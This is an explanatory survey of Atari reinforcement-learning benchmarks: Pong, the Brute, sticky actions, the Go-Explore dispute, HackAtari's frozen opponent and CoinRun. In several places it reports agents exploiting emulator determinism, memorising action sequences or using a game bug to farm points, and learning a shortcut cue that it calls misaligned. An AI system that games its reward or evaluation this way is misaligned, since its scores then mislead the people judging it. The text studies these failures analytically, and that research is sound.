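The standard training length since 2015 has been 50 million decisions, or 200 million frames, which is more than 38 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Castro mistakenly gives it as 38 hours. The Atari 100k benchmark allows 100,000 decisions, or 400,000 frames, which is 1 hour and 51 minutes of play. The 2013 agent trained on 10 million frames, or about 46 hours.

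With the large training budget, Pong scores no longer distinguish good methods from one another. *Rainbow* (2017), which combined several improvements to DQN, reports Pong scores between 19.5 and 21.0 for all seven variants it lists. The same variants' scores in Asterix range from about 4,400 to 428,000.

Pong is still a useful comparison when the training budget is small. *Memento 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 20.1 for EfficientZero and 20.8 for EfficientZero V2 after 400,000 frames. Both learn a model of the game and use it to search ahead. DreamerV3, which also learns a model, reached only −5.5 on this budget when Lu and colleagues trained it. Some methods can therefore reach 20 in under two hours of play, about 1/500 of the standard budget, but strong results elsewhere don't guarantee it.

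Zhao and colleagues used far fewer frames, 9,504, or less than three minutes of play. They had a language model write down the rules of Pong, turn them into a program that predicts the movement of the ball and paddles, and correct both when a prediction failed. For example, its first rule for bounces allowed no horizontal returns, and the model changed the rule after a ball hit the centre of a paddle and came back horizontally. The finished controller, which ran without the language model, won 21–0 in each of three test games with different openings. The same language model scored −19 when it chose every move directly from the two latest observations.

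The 9,504 frames are not quite comparable with the other frame counts. The language model already had knowledge from its earlier training, possibly including knowledge of Pong, while DQN starts from random weights. The figure also appears to leave out games played to check progress. Learning stopped when the controller won a separate game 21–0, and even the shortest of the three test games took 3,358 actions, or about 13,400 frames, which is already more than 9,504. Three games are also a small test, though three wins without conceding a point are hard to explain by luck.

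### What a Pong score is evidence for

Pong is a better test than CartPole of whether an implementation works. The image processing, replay memory and target network must all work reasonably well before an agent can average a score of 20, and randomly guessing its 1.7 million weights is not a realistic shortcut. A DQN that still scores near −21 after tens of millions of frames probably has a bug.

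A score near 21 is weak evidence that one method beats another, unless the comparison is about how much play each needed. It is even weaker evidence for claims about the trained agent, which has played against only one opponent, with one paddle speed and one set of colours, and could be relying on the opponent's movements instead of following the ball. The reward counts only points, so the score doesn't measure safety.

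### Strong players with poor models of the game

An agent that learns a model of Pong and then wins does not necessarily have an accurate model. Lu and colleagues tested whether winning implies accuracy in July 2026, using five agents that each learn a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next from past observations and actions. Such an agent alternates between playing the real game, updating its world model, and practising inside that model.

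Each agent trained on the 100k budget, and its world model was then frozen. In the first test, a separate PPO controller trained in the real game played inside each frozen model. All five models made visible mistakes. In DreamerV3's version of Pong the ball disappeared, in Simulus's it reversed direction for no reason, and in STORM's the paddle did not respond properly to the controls.

In the second test, Lu and colleagues used the agent's own learning procedure to train a new policy from scratch entirely inside each frozen model, then had the policy play 20 games of real Pong.

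| Agent | Original agent's score | New policy, trained only in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of the five original agents were strong, but DreamerV3 usually lost. New policies trained using the four strong agents' world models did not learn to win, and the one trained using STORM's lost every game 21–0.

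Each agent and each new policy was trained with a single seed, so the exact size of each drop is uncertain. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the four strong agents' scores fell by 29 to 40 points. Four of the five agents were also tested this way on the 26 games of the Atari 100k benchmark, where the new policies did worse than the originals in 93 of 104 comparisons.

Lu and colleagues suggest that a world model may only need to be accurate in situations close to those the agent currently encounters. While the agent trains, fresh data from the real game keeps correcting the model. A policy trained from scratch inside a frozen model visits other situations, where the model's errors go uncorrected. They tested this idea by freezing the models partway through training while the policies kept learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, as predicted, but TWISTER declined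 less and Simulus did not decline at all, so the idea can be only part of the explanation.

The ball is a tiny part of the picture, so a model can predict almost every pixel correctly and still get the ball wrong. Lu and colleagues therefore retrained the world models with an extra penalty for errors around the ball, this time with three seeds each. New policies trained inside four of the five models improved by 6 to 12 points on average, while STORM's stayed at −21. The best average score was −1.0, with DIAMOND's model.

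## The Brute: a program that memorised Atari games

Unless someone adds randomness, the Atari emulator is deterministic, so every game starts in the same state and the same actions always produce the same game. A program can therefore score well by searching for a good sequence of button presses and playing it back, without responding to anything on the screen. For this reason, a score of 20 at Pong does not by itself show that an agent is responding to the ball.

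### Why the emulator repeats itself

The Atari 2600 console had no hardware source of random numbers. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, explain how programmers worked around this. Many games stepped through a fixed list of random-looking numbers, one per frame, even while the title screen was showing. People started playing at unpredictable times, so each session began at a different place in the list. Other games used the player's moves as a source of randomness.

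A program can start an Atari game on the same frame every time and repeat its moves exactly. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) also contains code that makes every game begin from the same configuration.

### How the Brute works

Some of the ALE's developers wrote a program, the Brute, to exploit this. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues introduced it in a 2015 extended abstract, *The Arcade Learning Environment*, and Machado and colleagues later described it in full.

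The Brute stores its experience as a tree. The root is the start of the game, and each branch is an action together with the screen and reward that followed it. Each point in the tree therefore represents a history, the complete record of a game so far. The program repeats four steps.

1. At each decision it looks up the current history and takes the action with the highest stored value. An untried action has a value of minus infinity, so the program prefers any path it knows. At a point it has never reached, all actions tie and it picks one at random.
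2. Occasionally it takes a random action instead. The listed settings put the chance at 0.005 / log(n + 2), where n is the number of earlier visits to that point. With natural logarithms, that is about 0.7% at a new point and 0.07% after a thousand visits. (The paper's general description of the algorithm gives a rate roughly ten times higher.)
3. When the game ends, it works backwards from the last action to the first and updates each value: q(h, a) = r + max_b q(h′, b). Here h is the history, a the action, r the reward and h′ the history that results.
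4. It starts a new game.

Suppose the best game so far scored 600 points, 400 of them after the 900th decision. In a new game, the Brute replays the same opening, takes a random action at that decision, and earns 450 points from there. The new action is worth 450 points, more than the old one's 400, so from then on the Brute replays the new path, which scores 650 in total. One try is enough to establish the value, because the emulator will give the same result for the same actions.

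The Brute uses the screen only to identify the game's history so far. If two games differ by one early move, it treats everything after that move as unrelated, even when the pictures look the same. Unlike DQN's network, it can't apply what it learned in one game to a similar situation in another.

### How well memorising worked

Machado and colleagues ran the Brute on five games for 50 million frames each and compared it with DQN and a version of the linear method Sarsa. Each score is an average over the last 100 games of training, across 24 runs for the Brute and Sarsa and five for DQN.

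The Brute won on Asterix, with 6,909 points against 4,173 for Sarsa and 3,501 for DQN, and on Space Invaders, with about twice the score of either learner. It lost on the other three games. On Freeway, where the player steers a chicken across a busy road, it averaged 1.1 points while the others reached about 32. It probably failed there because it explores with random moves. The chicken scores only on reaching the far side, and random moves rarely get it there, so the Brute has almost nothing to store.

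The 2015 abstract, which used a different evaluation protocol, reported that the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. A high score in a deterministic emulator is therefore poor evidence that an agent responds to what is on the screen.

### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues proposed a remedy that interferes slightly with the controls. At every frame, the emulator ignores the agent's choice with probability ς and carries out the previous action again:

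- Aₜ = a, with probability 1 − ς
- Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁, with probability ς

Here a is the action the agent chooses and Aₜ is the action the emulator carries out. ς is usually 0.25, so a change of action takes effect at once 75% of the time, one frame late 19% of the time and two frames late 5% of the time. The chance of a delay of exactly k frames is ςᵏ(1 − ς), though the paper prints the exponent on the wrong factor. The average delay is a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds.

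That is enough to ruin a memorised plan. If a plan changes action 10 times, the chance that every change happens on time is 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%. With 100 changes, it is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion. A full-length game in these experiments had 3,600 decisions, so a plan could easily contain hundreds of changes.

A player who can adjust will usually still hit the ball if the paddle starts moving one frame late. The Brute can't adjust, because it treats a screen that differs by a single pixel as a new history, for which it has no stored values.

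The table gives the average scores after 50 million frames. In the sticky columns, the programs used sticky actions in training as well as in testing, so the Brute had the chance to adapt.

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | Sarsa | Sarsa, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
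| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost more than 95% of its score on Asterix and about 90% on Space Invaders. DQN lost 11% on Asterix and gained slightly on Space Invaders, so it had not been relying on exact repetition. Sarsa lost nearly a fifth of its score on each game, which suggests that sticky actions can also make a game somewhat harder for agents that respond to the screen.

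Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) found the same tendency with *Dopamine*, their software package for reinforcement learning research. Sticky actions usually lowered the scores of DQN and Rainbow, but Rainbow stayed ahead. They turned sticky actions on by default in Dopamine, although the original published versions of its agents, including DQN, had not used them. Comparing an older score with a newer one can therefore make the newer method look worse than it is.

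### Other ways to add randomness

The older remedy was to start each game with a random number of idle actions, up to 30. This gives at most 31 starting points, and each game is deterministic after that, so a memorising program would need at most 31 plans instead of one. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well. In Freeway the wait has no effect.

Hausknecht and Stone tried a longer wait, of up to 499 steps, on 61 games. They compared an agent known to memorise action sequences with one that had evolved while 0.5% of its actions were random. The wait disrupted the memorising agent but also badly hurt the other one. Randomly repeating the previous action, which is essentially what sticky actions do, hurt the memorising agent most and the other one least.

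Human starts give the agent more varied situations, but the game is still deterministic afterwards, and the researcher's choice of starting positions affects the scores. In Pong, an agent that starts late in a game can't reach 21 points, which may partly explain DQN's lower Pong score under human starts.

Action noise replaces some of the agent's choices with random ones. This defeats memorising but can be harsh. In Q\*bert, where the character hops around a pyramid, the player loses a life if one random hop goes over the edge. With sticky actions, the agent can protect itself by sending a "do nothing" command before landing near the edge, since the emulator is unlikely to keep repeating the old move for long.

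Gym originally used random frame skips, in which each action lasts a random number of frames. This is the closest alternative to sticky actions, but the agent can't react until the action is over. Each new action also starts immediately, which gives the agent perfect reaction time. Because actions vary in length, the discount on a future reward also varies by chance.

### The dispute over Go-Explore

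A public argument about how much determinism to allow began in November 2018. In *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) announced that their team at Uber had beaten a game at which most learning methods had failed. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through a maze of rooms and may need hundreds of correct actions to earn the next reward. Go-Explore averaged more than 400,000 points, compared with a previous best average of 11,347.

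Go-Explore's first phase resembles the Brute. It keeps an archive of situations and the best action sequence that leads to each one. It picks a situation, returns to it, tries random actions from there, and saves anything new. But it groups similar situations by shrinking the screen to 11 × 8 pixels in eight shades of grey. It also returns to a situation by reloading a saved emulator state, and it solved the first level 45 times faster this way than by replaying the actions. In the highest-scoring version, the archive used game-specific facts, such as the character's position, room and keys.

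The second phase turns these fragile sequences into a policy. A neural network starts near the end of a recorded game and trains with PPO until it matches the recorded score. It then starts a little earlier, and so on back to the beginning. In the first experiments this phase included random waits at the start but no sticky actions.

Searching a deterministic game this thoroughly also turns up its bugs. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that 57 of 100 runs solved the first level without game-specific facts. In 51 of those runs, the best sequence used a bug that keeps the character in a treasure room where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. The team removed those sequences before training the networks.

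The Register (2018) reported within days that critics attributed Go-Explore's success to the game's determinism. One objection in Irpan's blog post *Quick Opinions on Go-Explore* (2018) was that Uber had compared its scores with results obtained under sticky actions without using sticky actions itself. Irpan thought Uber could easily fix this by repeating the second phase with sticky actions.

Irpan was more concerned about the training. Both phases relied on being able to set the emulator to a chosen state, which the best earlier method never did. A solution found without randomness might also be the wrong one to make robust to it. Irpan's example is an archery range with a tiny target worth 100 points and a wide one worth 50. In still air, a perfect archer aims at the tiny target. If wind cuts the hit rate to, say, 10% on the tiny target and 90% on the wide one, a shot at the tiny target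 earns 10 points on average and a shot at the wide one earns 45. An agent whose training starts from the still-air solution may keep aiming at the tiny target.

Lehman and colleagues replied in December. They had followed the older convention of random waits and had not known that the field was moving away from it. They tested their existing networks with sticky actions, then retrained them. The table gives average scores, including those from the 2019 paper.

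| Test | Montezuma's Revenge, no game-specific facts | Montezuma's Revenge, with them | Pitfall, with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random waits only | 35,410 | 469,209 | over 21,000 |
| Same networks, sticky actions | 19,540 | 72,543 | 4,655 |
| Retrained with sticky actions | 33,836 | 281,264 | 20,527 |
| 2019 paper, both kinds of randomness | 43,763 | 666,474 | 59,494 |

In the second row, the networks lost between 45% and 85% of their scores, which shows how weak a test the random waits had been. The networks still outscored earlier methods, and retraining recovered much of the loss.

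Lehman and colleagues argued that whether training must include randomness depends on the problem. Sometimes only the finished policy has to cope with randomness. A robot, for example, may train in a simulator, and they saw no reason to object to a deterministic simulator if the robot works reliably afterwards. In other cases no simulator exists, and the method has to learn under randomness from the start. They proposed a separate benchmark for each kind of problem and acknowledged that they had not tested Go-Explore on the second kind.

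This is a good answer for claims about the trained agent, because a network that averages 33,836 under sticky actions isn't replaying a memorised sequence of actions. It is a weaker answer for claims about the method. Most of Go-Explore's competitors had to explore under randomness, without reloading saved states, so its lead partly reflects easier training conditions.

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, later tested a version that doesn't reload saved states. A network learns to return to a chosen situation by playing, so it copes with randomness throughout training. Given game-specific facts, it averaged 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall, both higher than the average human score. The version that reloads states, given similar facts, averaged 1,731,645 and 102,571. The gap suggests that reloading is a large advantage, though the version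 without it was still improving when training stopped.

### What sticky actions leave untested

Sticky actions change only the timing of the agent's moves, and only slightly. The layout of rooms in Montezuma's Revenge stays the same, so a network can memorise the map and still adjust to the delays. A policy that always sends the same action, such as holding "up" throughout Freeway, isn't affected.

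An agent that does well under sticky actions must be correcting for small delays, but the test doesn't show which cues it uses. Agents trained with sticky actions can still depend on a shortcut, such as the movements of Pong's built-in opponent. Hausknecht and Stone suggested in 2015 that two-player games might be the best way to avoid determinism, because the other player would supply the randomness, but the opponent in Gym's standard Pong is a fixed program.

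## Pong with a changed opponent

The opponent in Gym's Pong follows a fixed rule, moving its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle is nearly always close to the ball's height. A learning agent can therefore tell how high the ball is from either the ball or the opponent's paddle.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that trained agents depend on the opponent's paddle and can no longer play when it disappears from the screen. These agents beat the opponent easily in the normal game, so their scores did not reveal the problem.

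### How closely the paddle follows the ball

To measure the link between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle, Delfosse and colleagues recorded both every ten frames while an agent played random moves for 100,000 frames. The Pearson correlation, which is 100% when two quantities lie exactly on a rising straight line, was 99.6%. The Spearman and Kendall correlations, which compare only the order of the values, were 99.5% and 96.4%.

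A random agent rarely returns the ball, so these figures mostly describe very short rallies. A skilled agent wins points with shots the opponent can't reach, so the correlation is probably lower in its games. But the agent most needs to know the ball's height when the ball is coming towards it, and at that point the opponent has usually just hit the ball and is still level with it.

The agent doesn't need an exact reading either. Its paddle is 16 pixels tall and moves over a range of 156 pixels, so it can still hit the ball when the agent is off by a few pixels.

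### A policy that a person can read

A network with 1.7 million weights gives no direct view of what it relies on. Delfosse and colleagues found the shortcut because they had built agents, called SCoBots, whose decisions a person can follow. They built each agent in four steps:

1. A program turns the screen into a list of objects with their positions, sizes and colours. In these experiments it read them from the emulator's memory.
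2. Fixed formulas calculate relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them.
3. A small neural network learns with PPO to choose actions from these numbers.
4. An algorithm copies the trained network into a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the numbers that ends in an action.

In a skiing game, the decision tree steered right in one situation because the skier was more than 15 pixels from the left flag, which is a sensible reason. The Pong tree instead based its move on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

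The tree agents played well in normal Pong, averaging 17.2, slightly above the 16.4 of a PPO agent that learned from pixels. Both kinds of agent trained for 20 million frames with sticky actions, so they hadn't simply memorised a sequence of moves.

Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the agents relied on the paddle rather than the ball because the ball flickers, which makes the paddle the steadier signal. This explanation fits less well for agents that use the standard preprocessing, which merges pairs of frames to remove flicker.

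### Hiding the opponent, then removing it

To test whether pixel-based agents shared the tree agents' weakness, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it playing, and ran the trained agents without further training. The ball looked and moved as before, but both the tree agents and the pixel-based PPO agents dropped to about the level of random play, which in Pong means losing almost every point. Several DQN agents dropped similarly.

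Delfosse and colleagues fixed the tree agents by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training again. The new agents averaged 17.5 and could also play against the invisible opponent. The second result is almost automatic, since hiding an object changes nothing for an agent that never receives it. The 17.5 is more informative because it shows that an agent can win at Pong without knowing where its opponent is. It can win with steep shots off the edge of the paddle, which are hard for the opponent to reach.

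Agents trained with an added reward for keeping the paddle near the ball's height did not rely on the opponent either. They also learned faster at the start, because a beginner won a point about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230.

Both repairs require someone who already knows which cue is wrong. Deleting an object is easy only when the agent receives a list of objects. A pixel-based agent gets no list, so someone would have to erase the paddle from its images or change the training games.

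The normal score could not have guided the repair, because the agents averaged 17.2 with the shortcut and 17.5 without it, a smaller difference than the spread of almost 2 points between training runs.

### Why heat maps had suggested sound play

Researchers often try to explain an Atari agent with an importance map, or saliency map, which is a heat map laid over the screen that marks the pixels with the most influence on the agent's action. Delfosse and colleagues made these maps for PPO and DQN agents playing normal Pong, and the maps highlighted all three moving objects, the ball and both paddles. This agreed with maps that Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata published in 2018.

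A good player would also produce this pattern, because it needs the ball's position to hit it, its own paddle's position to move it, and the opponent's paddle's position to aim away from it. But the map would highlight the opponent's paddle even if the agent were using it to locate the ball. The map shows which pixels influence the network but not how the network uses them, so viewers assume the most reasonable explanation.

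The highlighted ball is harder to explain, since the agents could not play without the opponent. The ball may have affected the action only in combination with the opponent's paddle, in which case the map was too coarse to show this. Or the map may have been unfaithful, meaning that it marked pixels that hardly mattered. Delfosse and colleagues think their results cast doubt on both the detail and the faithfulness of such maps, though hiding the opponent does not show which problem is responsible.

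If a saliency map highlights the opponent's paddle, that is still a good reason to test the agent with the paddle removed. But the highlight is poor evidence that the agent uses the paddle for aiming, or that it will play well when the paddle behaves differently.

### HackAtari and the frozen opponent

Much of the same team then ran a larger test. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) introduced HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 altered versions of Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari changes them by overwriting values in the emulator's memory while the game runs.

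Its Pong variant freezes the opponent for part of each rally. The program reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory and, while the ball is travelling towards the agent, keeps resetting the opponent's height to its previous value, so the paddle stands still. Once the agent hits the ball back, the opponent can move again. The agent therefore cannot use the opponent's position to judge the ball's height when preparing to return it.

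Blüml and colleagues tested six pixel-based agents on 17 games with 32 variations in total, though one agent was available for only 12 games. The agents had trained for 200 million frames on the normal games, with sticky actions, but had not trained on the variations. Each then played 30 episodes per version. Four of the agents, DQN and three of its descendants, are value-based. C51 estimates the whole range of likely returns instead of their average, M-DQN adds a term to the reward to steady learning, and i-DQN learns several successive value estimates at once. The other two are PPO and IMPALA, which adjusts its policy using experience from many copies of the game running in parallel.

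The table gives the Pong scores as interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column is calculated from these scores using the study's measure of change, which is the gain or loss divided by the agent's original lead over random play. Random play scored −20.6 in both versions.

| Agent | Normal Pong | Frozen opponent | Change |
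|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 (17 to 19) | −15 (−17 to −12) | −86% |
| M-DQN | 20 (18 to 20) | −16 (−18 to −12) | −89% |
| i-DQN | 19 (19 to 20) | −18 (−19 to −17) | −93% |
| PPO | 18 (14 to 19) | −15 (−17 to −13) | −85% |
| C51 | 5 (4 to 6) | −13 (−15 to −8) | −70% |
| IMPALA | 9 (7 to 11) | 6 (1 to 10) | −10% |

A score of −15 means losing by about 21 to 6. Five of the six agents went from winning to losing badly, although every object on the screen looked the same and the ball followed the same rules. IMPALA had the second-lowest score in normal Pong but was the only agent still winning against the frozen opponent, so anyone choosing the top scorer in normal Pong would have picked an agent that lost after the change.

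The confidence intervals may be too narrow. The study describes its three seeds as evaluation seeds in one place and as separately trained agents in another. If they were only evaluation seeds, the intervals leave out variation between training runs. But DQN, M-DQN, i-DQN and PPO show differences of more than 30 points, which are too large for this to matter much.

### How people did

Blüml and colleagues argue that people can handle these changes easily, and tested this in an online experiment. Each participant practised one normal game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, then played a variation for 15 minutes. The experiment covered 15 games with one variation each.

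The paper reports that 160 people completed the study and that 128 remained after the team excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical problems. One passage gives 134 without explanation, but the main description and the appendix both give 128, or eight or nine people per game.

People improved on 13 of the 15 games. In Freeway with all the cars stopped, their average rose from 18 to 36, while DQN's score fell from 27 to 0. In Pong they scored −15.2 (confidence interval −18 to −10) against the normal opponent and −12.2 (−17 to −6) against the frozen one. The intervals overlap a lot, so the Pong result alone is weak evidence that people found the variation easier.

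Two features of the design also favoured the human players. They all played the variation last, after at least 25 minutes of practice on the normal game. The sample instruction page, for Freeway, also has a line explaining that all cars are stopped. If the other groups got similar instructions, they knew what had changed, but the agents did not have this help.

The paper's title refers to adapting to change, which the Pong scores show is different from playing well. The human players were beginners who lost heavily in both versions. DQN scored about the same against the frozen opponent as they did against the normal one, and IMPALA scored 18 points higher than they did in the altered game. The percentage change also depends heavily on the starting score. The human players' 3-point gain counts as a 55% improvement because they started only about 5 points above random play, while IMPALA's 3-point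 loss counts as 10%.

### Is the altered game easier, or only unfamiliar?

Researchers had already shown that Atari agents perform poorly when a game changes. In 2018 Farebrother, Machado and Bowling tested DQN on other versions of its training games, using the game modes built into the Atari cartridges. Blüml and colleagues object that such versions can be harder than the original, so a lower score might only reflect the extra difficulty. They therefore chose changes that should make a game easier.

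The frozen opponent seems easier to beat. The opponent normally stays level with the ball while the ball flies towards the agent, so it is well placed when the ball comes back. When frozen, it starts from wherever it last hit the ball and usually has further to go. An agent that follows the ball should therefore do at least as well as before.

Pong against a frozen opponent is easier, but it can still be unfamiliar to the agent. During training, the agent almost never saw an approaching ball that was far from the opponent's height. The training data therefore gave it no reason to prefer the ball over the opponent's paddle as a cue, or the reverse, and a network may behave unpredictably when the two disagree. A low score could mean that the agent steers by the opponent's paddle, or only that the new combination of positions disrupted it.

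Other results in the study show how easily a visual change can make pixel-based networks fail. When HackAtari coloured the agent's boxer red, DQN's score in Boxing fell from 92 to −2. The agent may have had good tactics but failed to recognise its own boxer, so a sudden drop in score after a change doesn't reveal which cue the agent had been using.

The evidence for the shortcut in Pong is stronger than that. The decision tree explicitly used the distance between the paddles. Hiding the opponent and freezing it change the picture in quite different ways, and both made performance collapse. Some agents also kept winning. Blüml and colleagues tested PPO agents that receive masks of the objects on a blank background, and two versions of these scored 18 and 19 in normal Pong and 12 against the frozen opponent. They too had trained only on the normal game, so the unfamiliar positions alone don't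 make the variation unplayable.

These results make the shortcut the best explanation for the pixel-based agents, but they don't show how much each agent relies on it. A direct test would record where the agent puts its paddle when the ball and the frozen opponent are far apart. An agent that uses the opponent's position to place its own paddle should line up with the frozen one, while a confused agent should make less regular mistakes.

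### Whether "misaligned" is the right word

Both papers call the Pong agents misaligned. Delfosse and colleagues use the term for an agent that pursues a side-goal that matches the intended goal in training but not later. In Pong, the side-goal would be to stay level with the opponent's paddle.

The argument for using the word is that the designers wanted an agent that plays the ball, and they got one that does something else that looks the same in training. The argument against it is that the reward counted only points, and the shortcut earned nearly as many as the game allows.

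How the agent fails also matters. In CoinRun, a platform game, agents that had always found a coin at the end of the level kept running skilfully to the end after researchers moved the coin. That looks like competent pursuit of the wrong goal. A Pong agent facing a frozen opponent loses points, which looks more like a loss of skill. Unless someone shows that the agent is trying to match the height of its opponent's paddle, "shortcut" describes the evidence better, because it only makes a claim about the cue the agent uses.

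If the reward is wrong, more varied training won't help, because the agent will still learn to maximise the wrong thing. But Pong's reward is fine, so training against opponents that move in different ways should make the opponent's paddle useless as a guide to the ball.

### Why IMPALA held up

Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA did better because it collects experience from many games at once, corrects for some of that experience coming from a slightly outdated policy, and changes the policy more smoothly. They did not test these explanations separately.

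The network could also explain IMPALA's different result. According to the main text, IMPALA used a more complex network while the other agents used the standard one from the 2015 DQN paper. But according to the appendix, the team's own PPO agents also used an IMPALA-style network. If the main text is right, the network could explain the whole difference, but if the appendix is right, it can't be the only reason, because PPO fell to −15. Training PPO and IMPALA with each of the two networks would show how much the network matters.

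IMPALA's weaker play in normal Pong might also have helped, if it had not yet learned to exploit the opponent's movements as fully as the others had, but C51 was weaker still and collapsed. The different test setup also complicates the comparison. The team ran IMPALA on a different computer with different software because its code needed another package to run the games.

The result does not prove that IMPALA avoids shortcuts in general, since its score fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 games in the human study.

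### Limits of HackAtari and what JAXtari adds

Blüml and colleagues list three limitations of their study. Atari games are simple and stylised, so the results may not carry over to more realistic tasks. Researchers could start tuning agents to the published variations, which would make the test less informative. The variations have no common scale of difficulty, so a 50% drop in one game may not mean the same as a 50% drop in another.

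Editing memory can also change only what the game stores there. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) reimplements 45 Atari games in JAX, a programming library for fast computation on graphics processors. Researchers can now edit a game's rules directly. The Pong version includes the frozen opponent, an opponent that moves at random, and options to shift either paddle sideways or change the colours.

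The rewritten games are also much faster. A PPO agent learning from pixels completes 100 million decisions, twice the standard Atari training length, in 32 minutes on average on a single graphics processor. This speed makes it practical to train on many versions of a game as well as test on them. For example, an agent trained on Pong against a randomly moving opponent would not be able to use the opponent's paddle to find the ball.

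In a first test, Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO on 15 of the games and ran it on altered versions without further training. Scores fell on most of them, including some of the simplified ones. This agrees with the HackAtari results, but the test is weaker in one respect. Sticky actions were switched off, so some of the drops could come from agents that had learned exact timings.

JAXtari rewrites the Atari games rather than emulating them, so small differences from the originals may remain. Its developers used language models to help check each game's rules against the old manuals, had people play both versions side by side, and compared PPO's learning curves on each. The curves were similar, but an agent trained on the original game can't be expected to work in the rewritten one.

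The JAXtari paper acknowledges that some changes to a game alter its goal or best strategy, in which case a different score is not evidence about whether the agent relied on shortcuts. For example, one Pong option adds 2 to the reward whenever the agent speeds up the ball, so an agent can gain points without playing better.

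## CoinRun: testing agents on levels they have not seen

The altered versions of Pong came decades after the game, and each one depended on someone thinking of a useful change. Gym did not supply new test levels because its designers had judged a hidden test set too expensive to run. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI built CoinRun, a game that does supply them. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, which gives the only reward. Touching an obstacle or enemy ends the episode, as does reaching the 1,000-step limit.

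A program builds each level from a number, the level's seed, and the same seed always produces the same level. There are 2³² seeds, about 4.3 billion, so an experimenter can train an agent on a few hundred levels and test it on others. (The level seed is separate from the random seed of a training run.)

The generalisation gap is the agent's average score on its training levels minus its average score on unseen levels. In CoinRun the score is the percentage of levels in which the agent gets the coin. An agent that scores 99 on its training levels and 67 on unseen levels has a gap of 32 points.

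### How many levels an agent needs

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained eight PPO agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and a ninth on a new random level in every episode. Each agent trained for 256 million steps and then played 10,000 test episodes with no further learning. The team ran the whole experiment five times, drawing new training levels each time.

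They also compared a small network, which has the three layers of filters that DQN used in 2015, with a 15-layer network from the work that introduced IMPALA. The gaps below are calculated from the unrounded scores.

| Training levels | Small network: training | Unseen | Gap | Deeper network: training | Unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
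| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

With 100 training levels, both agents solved almost every level they had practised on but failed a third of the new ones. The gap between success on practised and new levels fell below 2 percentage points at 4,000 training levels for the deeper network and at 16,000 for the smaller one.

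The small network's gap between training and test scores closed partly because its training score dropped by 10 points. At 16,000 levels both networks' gaps were tiny, but the small network failed about 12% of the new levels and the deeper one about 2%. The gap is therefore hard to interpret without the training and test scores.

The number of levels needed also depends on the game. When the same team trained agents to solve random mazes, the gap was still 11.7 points at 16,000 levels and fell below 1 point only at 64,000.

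### Bigger networks and regularisation

An even larger version of the deeper network, with more layers and twice as many filters in each, did better still on CoinRun. The team saw diminishing returns beyond that size.

They also tried regularisation, a family of techniques that discourage a network from memorising its training data. Researchers in supervised learning use it routinely, but it has no visible benefit when an agent trains and tests on the same levels. Cobbe and colleagues applied four techniques to agents with 500 training levels:

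- an L2 penalty, which keeps the network's weights small
- dropout, which switches off random units during training
- data augmentation, which here covered random rectangles of the screen with random colours
- batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network

All four improved scores on unseen levels, though dropout helped less than the L2 penalty. Combining the three methods other than dropout was only slightly better than using one of them, so they may all address much the same weakness.

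Randomness in the agent's actions helped more than any of these. The team either replaced some of the agent's choices with random ones or gave PPO a larger bonus for varied choices. The comparison is not quite even, because these agents trained for 512 million steps, twice as long as those with the L2 penalty. Randomness also does not replace training on more levels. Cobbe and colleagues cite experiments on small mazes in which sticky actions and random starts often failed to stop agents memorising the levels.

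### Procgen: sixteen games instead of one

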